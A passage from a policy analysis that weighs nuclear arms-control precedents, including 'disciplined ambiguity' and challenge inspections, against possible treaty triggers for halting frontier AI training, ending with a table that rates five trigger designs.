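In their 2026 Brookings commentary, *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age*, Nelson and O'Hanlon go further and recommend giving up binding limits on nuclear arms for now. The commentary followed the end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. They argue that equal ceilings cannot work among three powers when two of them are aligned, because Washington will not let Russia and China each match its arsenal, and those two will not accept a combined total below America's.

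Nelson and O'Hanlon propose "disciplined ambiguity" as an alternative. Governments would endorse rough benchmarks that discourage large increases without banning all growth. They would also exchange data, announce their plans, and monitor whether other governments were following their own announced plans. Nelson and O'Hanlon think that trying to remove all uncertainty can create false precision or lead states to prepare for the worst, so they would rather keep it "bounded and interpretable".

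For AI, the closest equivalent would be a political agreement to announce large training runs and share test results. The United States and China could sign that quickly, and it might make a later treaty easier, as the data exchanges under the Vienna Convention did. But it would have no trigger for a halt, so a government could announce a dangerous training run, carry it out as planned, and still comply.

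A treaty could also keep the duty but limit the vagueness. It might forbid the Panel to order a halt below 20 percent, require one above 30, and leave the range between to the Panel's judgement. Of the results in the previous section, 31 percent would then trigger a halt and 18 percent would not. But Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that the range has to be narrow, and two governments that can agree on a narrow range are close to agreeing on a single number.

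The nuclear argument does not transfer well to AI in other ways. Only two countries lead in frontier training, so the problem of two allied powers facing a third hardly arises, although the leader would still give up more in an equal halt. Disciplined ambiguity also depends on governments seeing roughly what their rivals are doing, which is harder with AI than with missiles. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the computing power of fewer than eight advanced chips, and nobody knows a reliable way to find every cluster of that size.

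### Judging a trigger by Finke's criteria

Finke offers four criteria, in order of importance, for deciding when to relax a limit on AI. First, the condition for relaxing it should be accurate, tracking the real level of risk even when companies try to game it. Second, it should preserve sovereignty by leaving states a plausible way out. Third, it should be verifiable, so that nobody can dispute whether the parties have met it. Fourth, it should have worked in earlier treaties.

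All four also apply to a condition that starts a halt, but the ranking should change. A limit stays in place while governments argue about relaxing it, so the dispute mostly costs money, but training continues while they argue about starting a halt. Verifiability should therefore rank at least second for a trigger. Accuracy still matters most, but companies would try as hard to avoid meeting a condition for a halt as they would to meet one for relaxing the limit, while a rival might want to set off the halt.

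Sovereignty matters in both cases because it affects whether states sign. Precedent is a weaker guide to triggers, since nearly 200 states have accepted challenge inspections and none has ever used them. Finke has no criterion for speed, which makes sense for relaxing a limit because the parties can wait, but a trigger needs one. The OPCW's team took 22 months from the vote that created it to its first report, longer than Gan's example allows for an entire pause.

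The ratings below are rough judgements, made quickly rather than based on precedent. Each rating covers one design on its own, but drafters could combine designs, for example by using the challenge inspection vote for the first step of the graduated clause.

| Design | What makes it easier to sign | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Speed | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
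| Named body picks the standard | No number to negotiate | High | Medium | Low | Low | A party rejects the body's authority or stops paying for it |
| Framework, then protocol | Hard choices come later | Unknown until the protocol | Unknown until the protocol | High | Low, unless limits apply at once | The protocol comes too late or never |
| Graduated standards | Small steps cost little, and parties can trade one figure for another | High | Medium | Medium | High for inspections and short pauses | Governments never go beyond inspections |
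| Reversed burden | Nobody has to make an accusation | Medium | Low | Low | High | No developer can prove safety, or developers submit only favourable tests |
| Fixed vote, open standard | Governments need not reveal how much risk they accept | Medium | High | Medium | High on paper | Nobody makes a request, or members vote with their allies |
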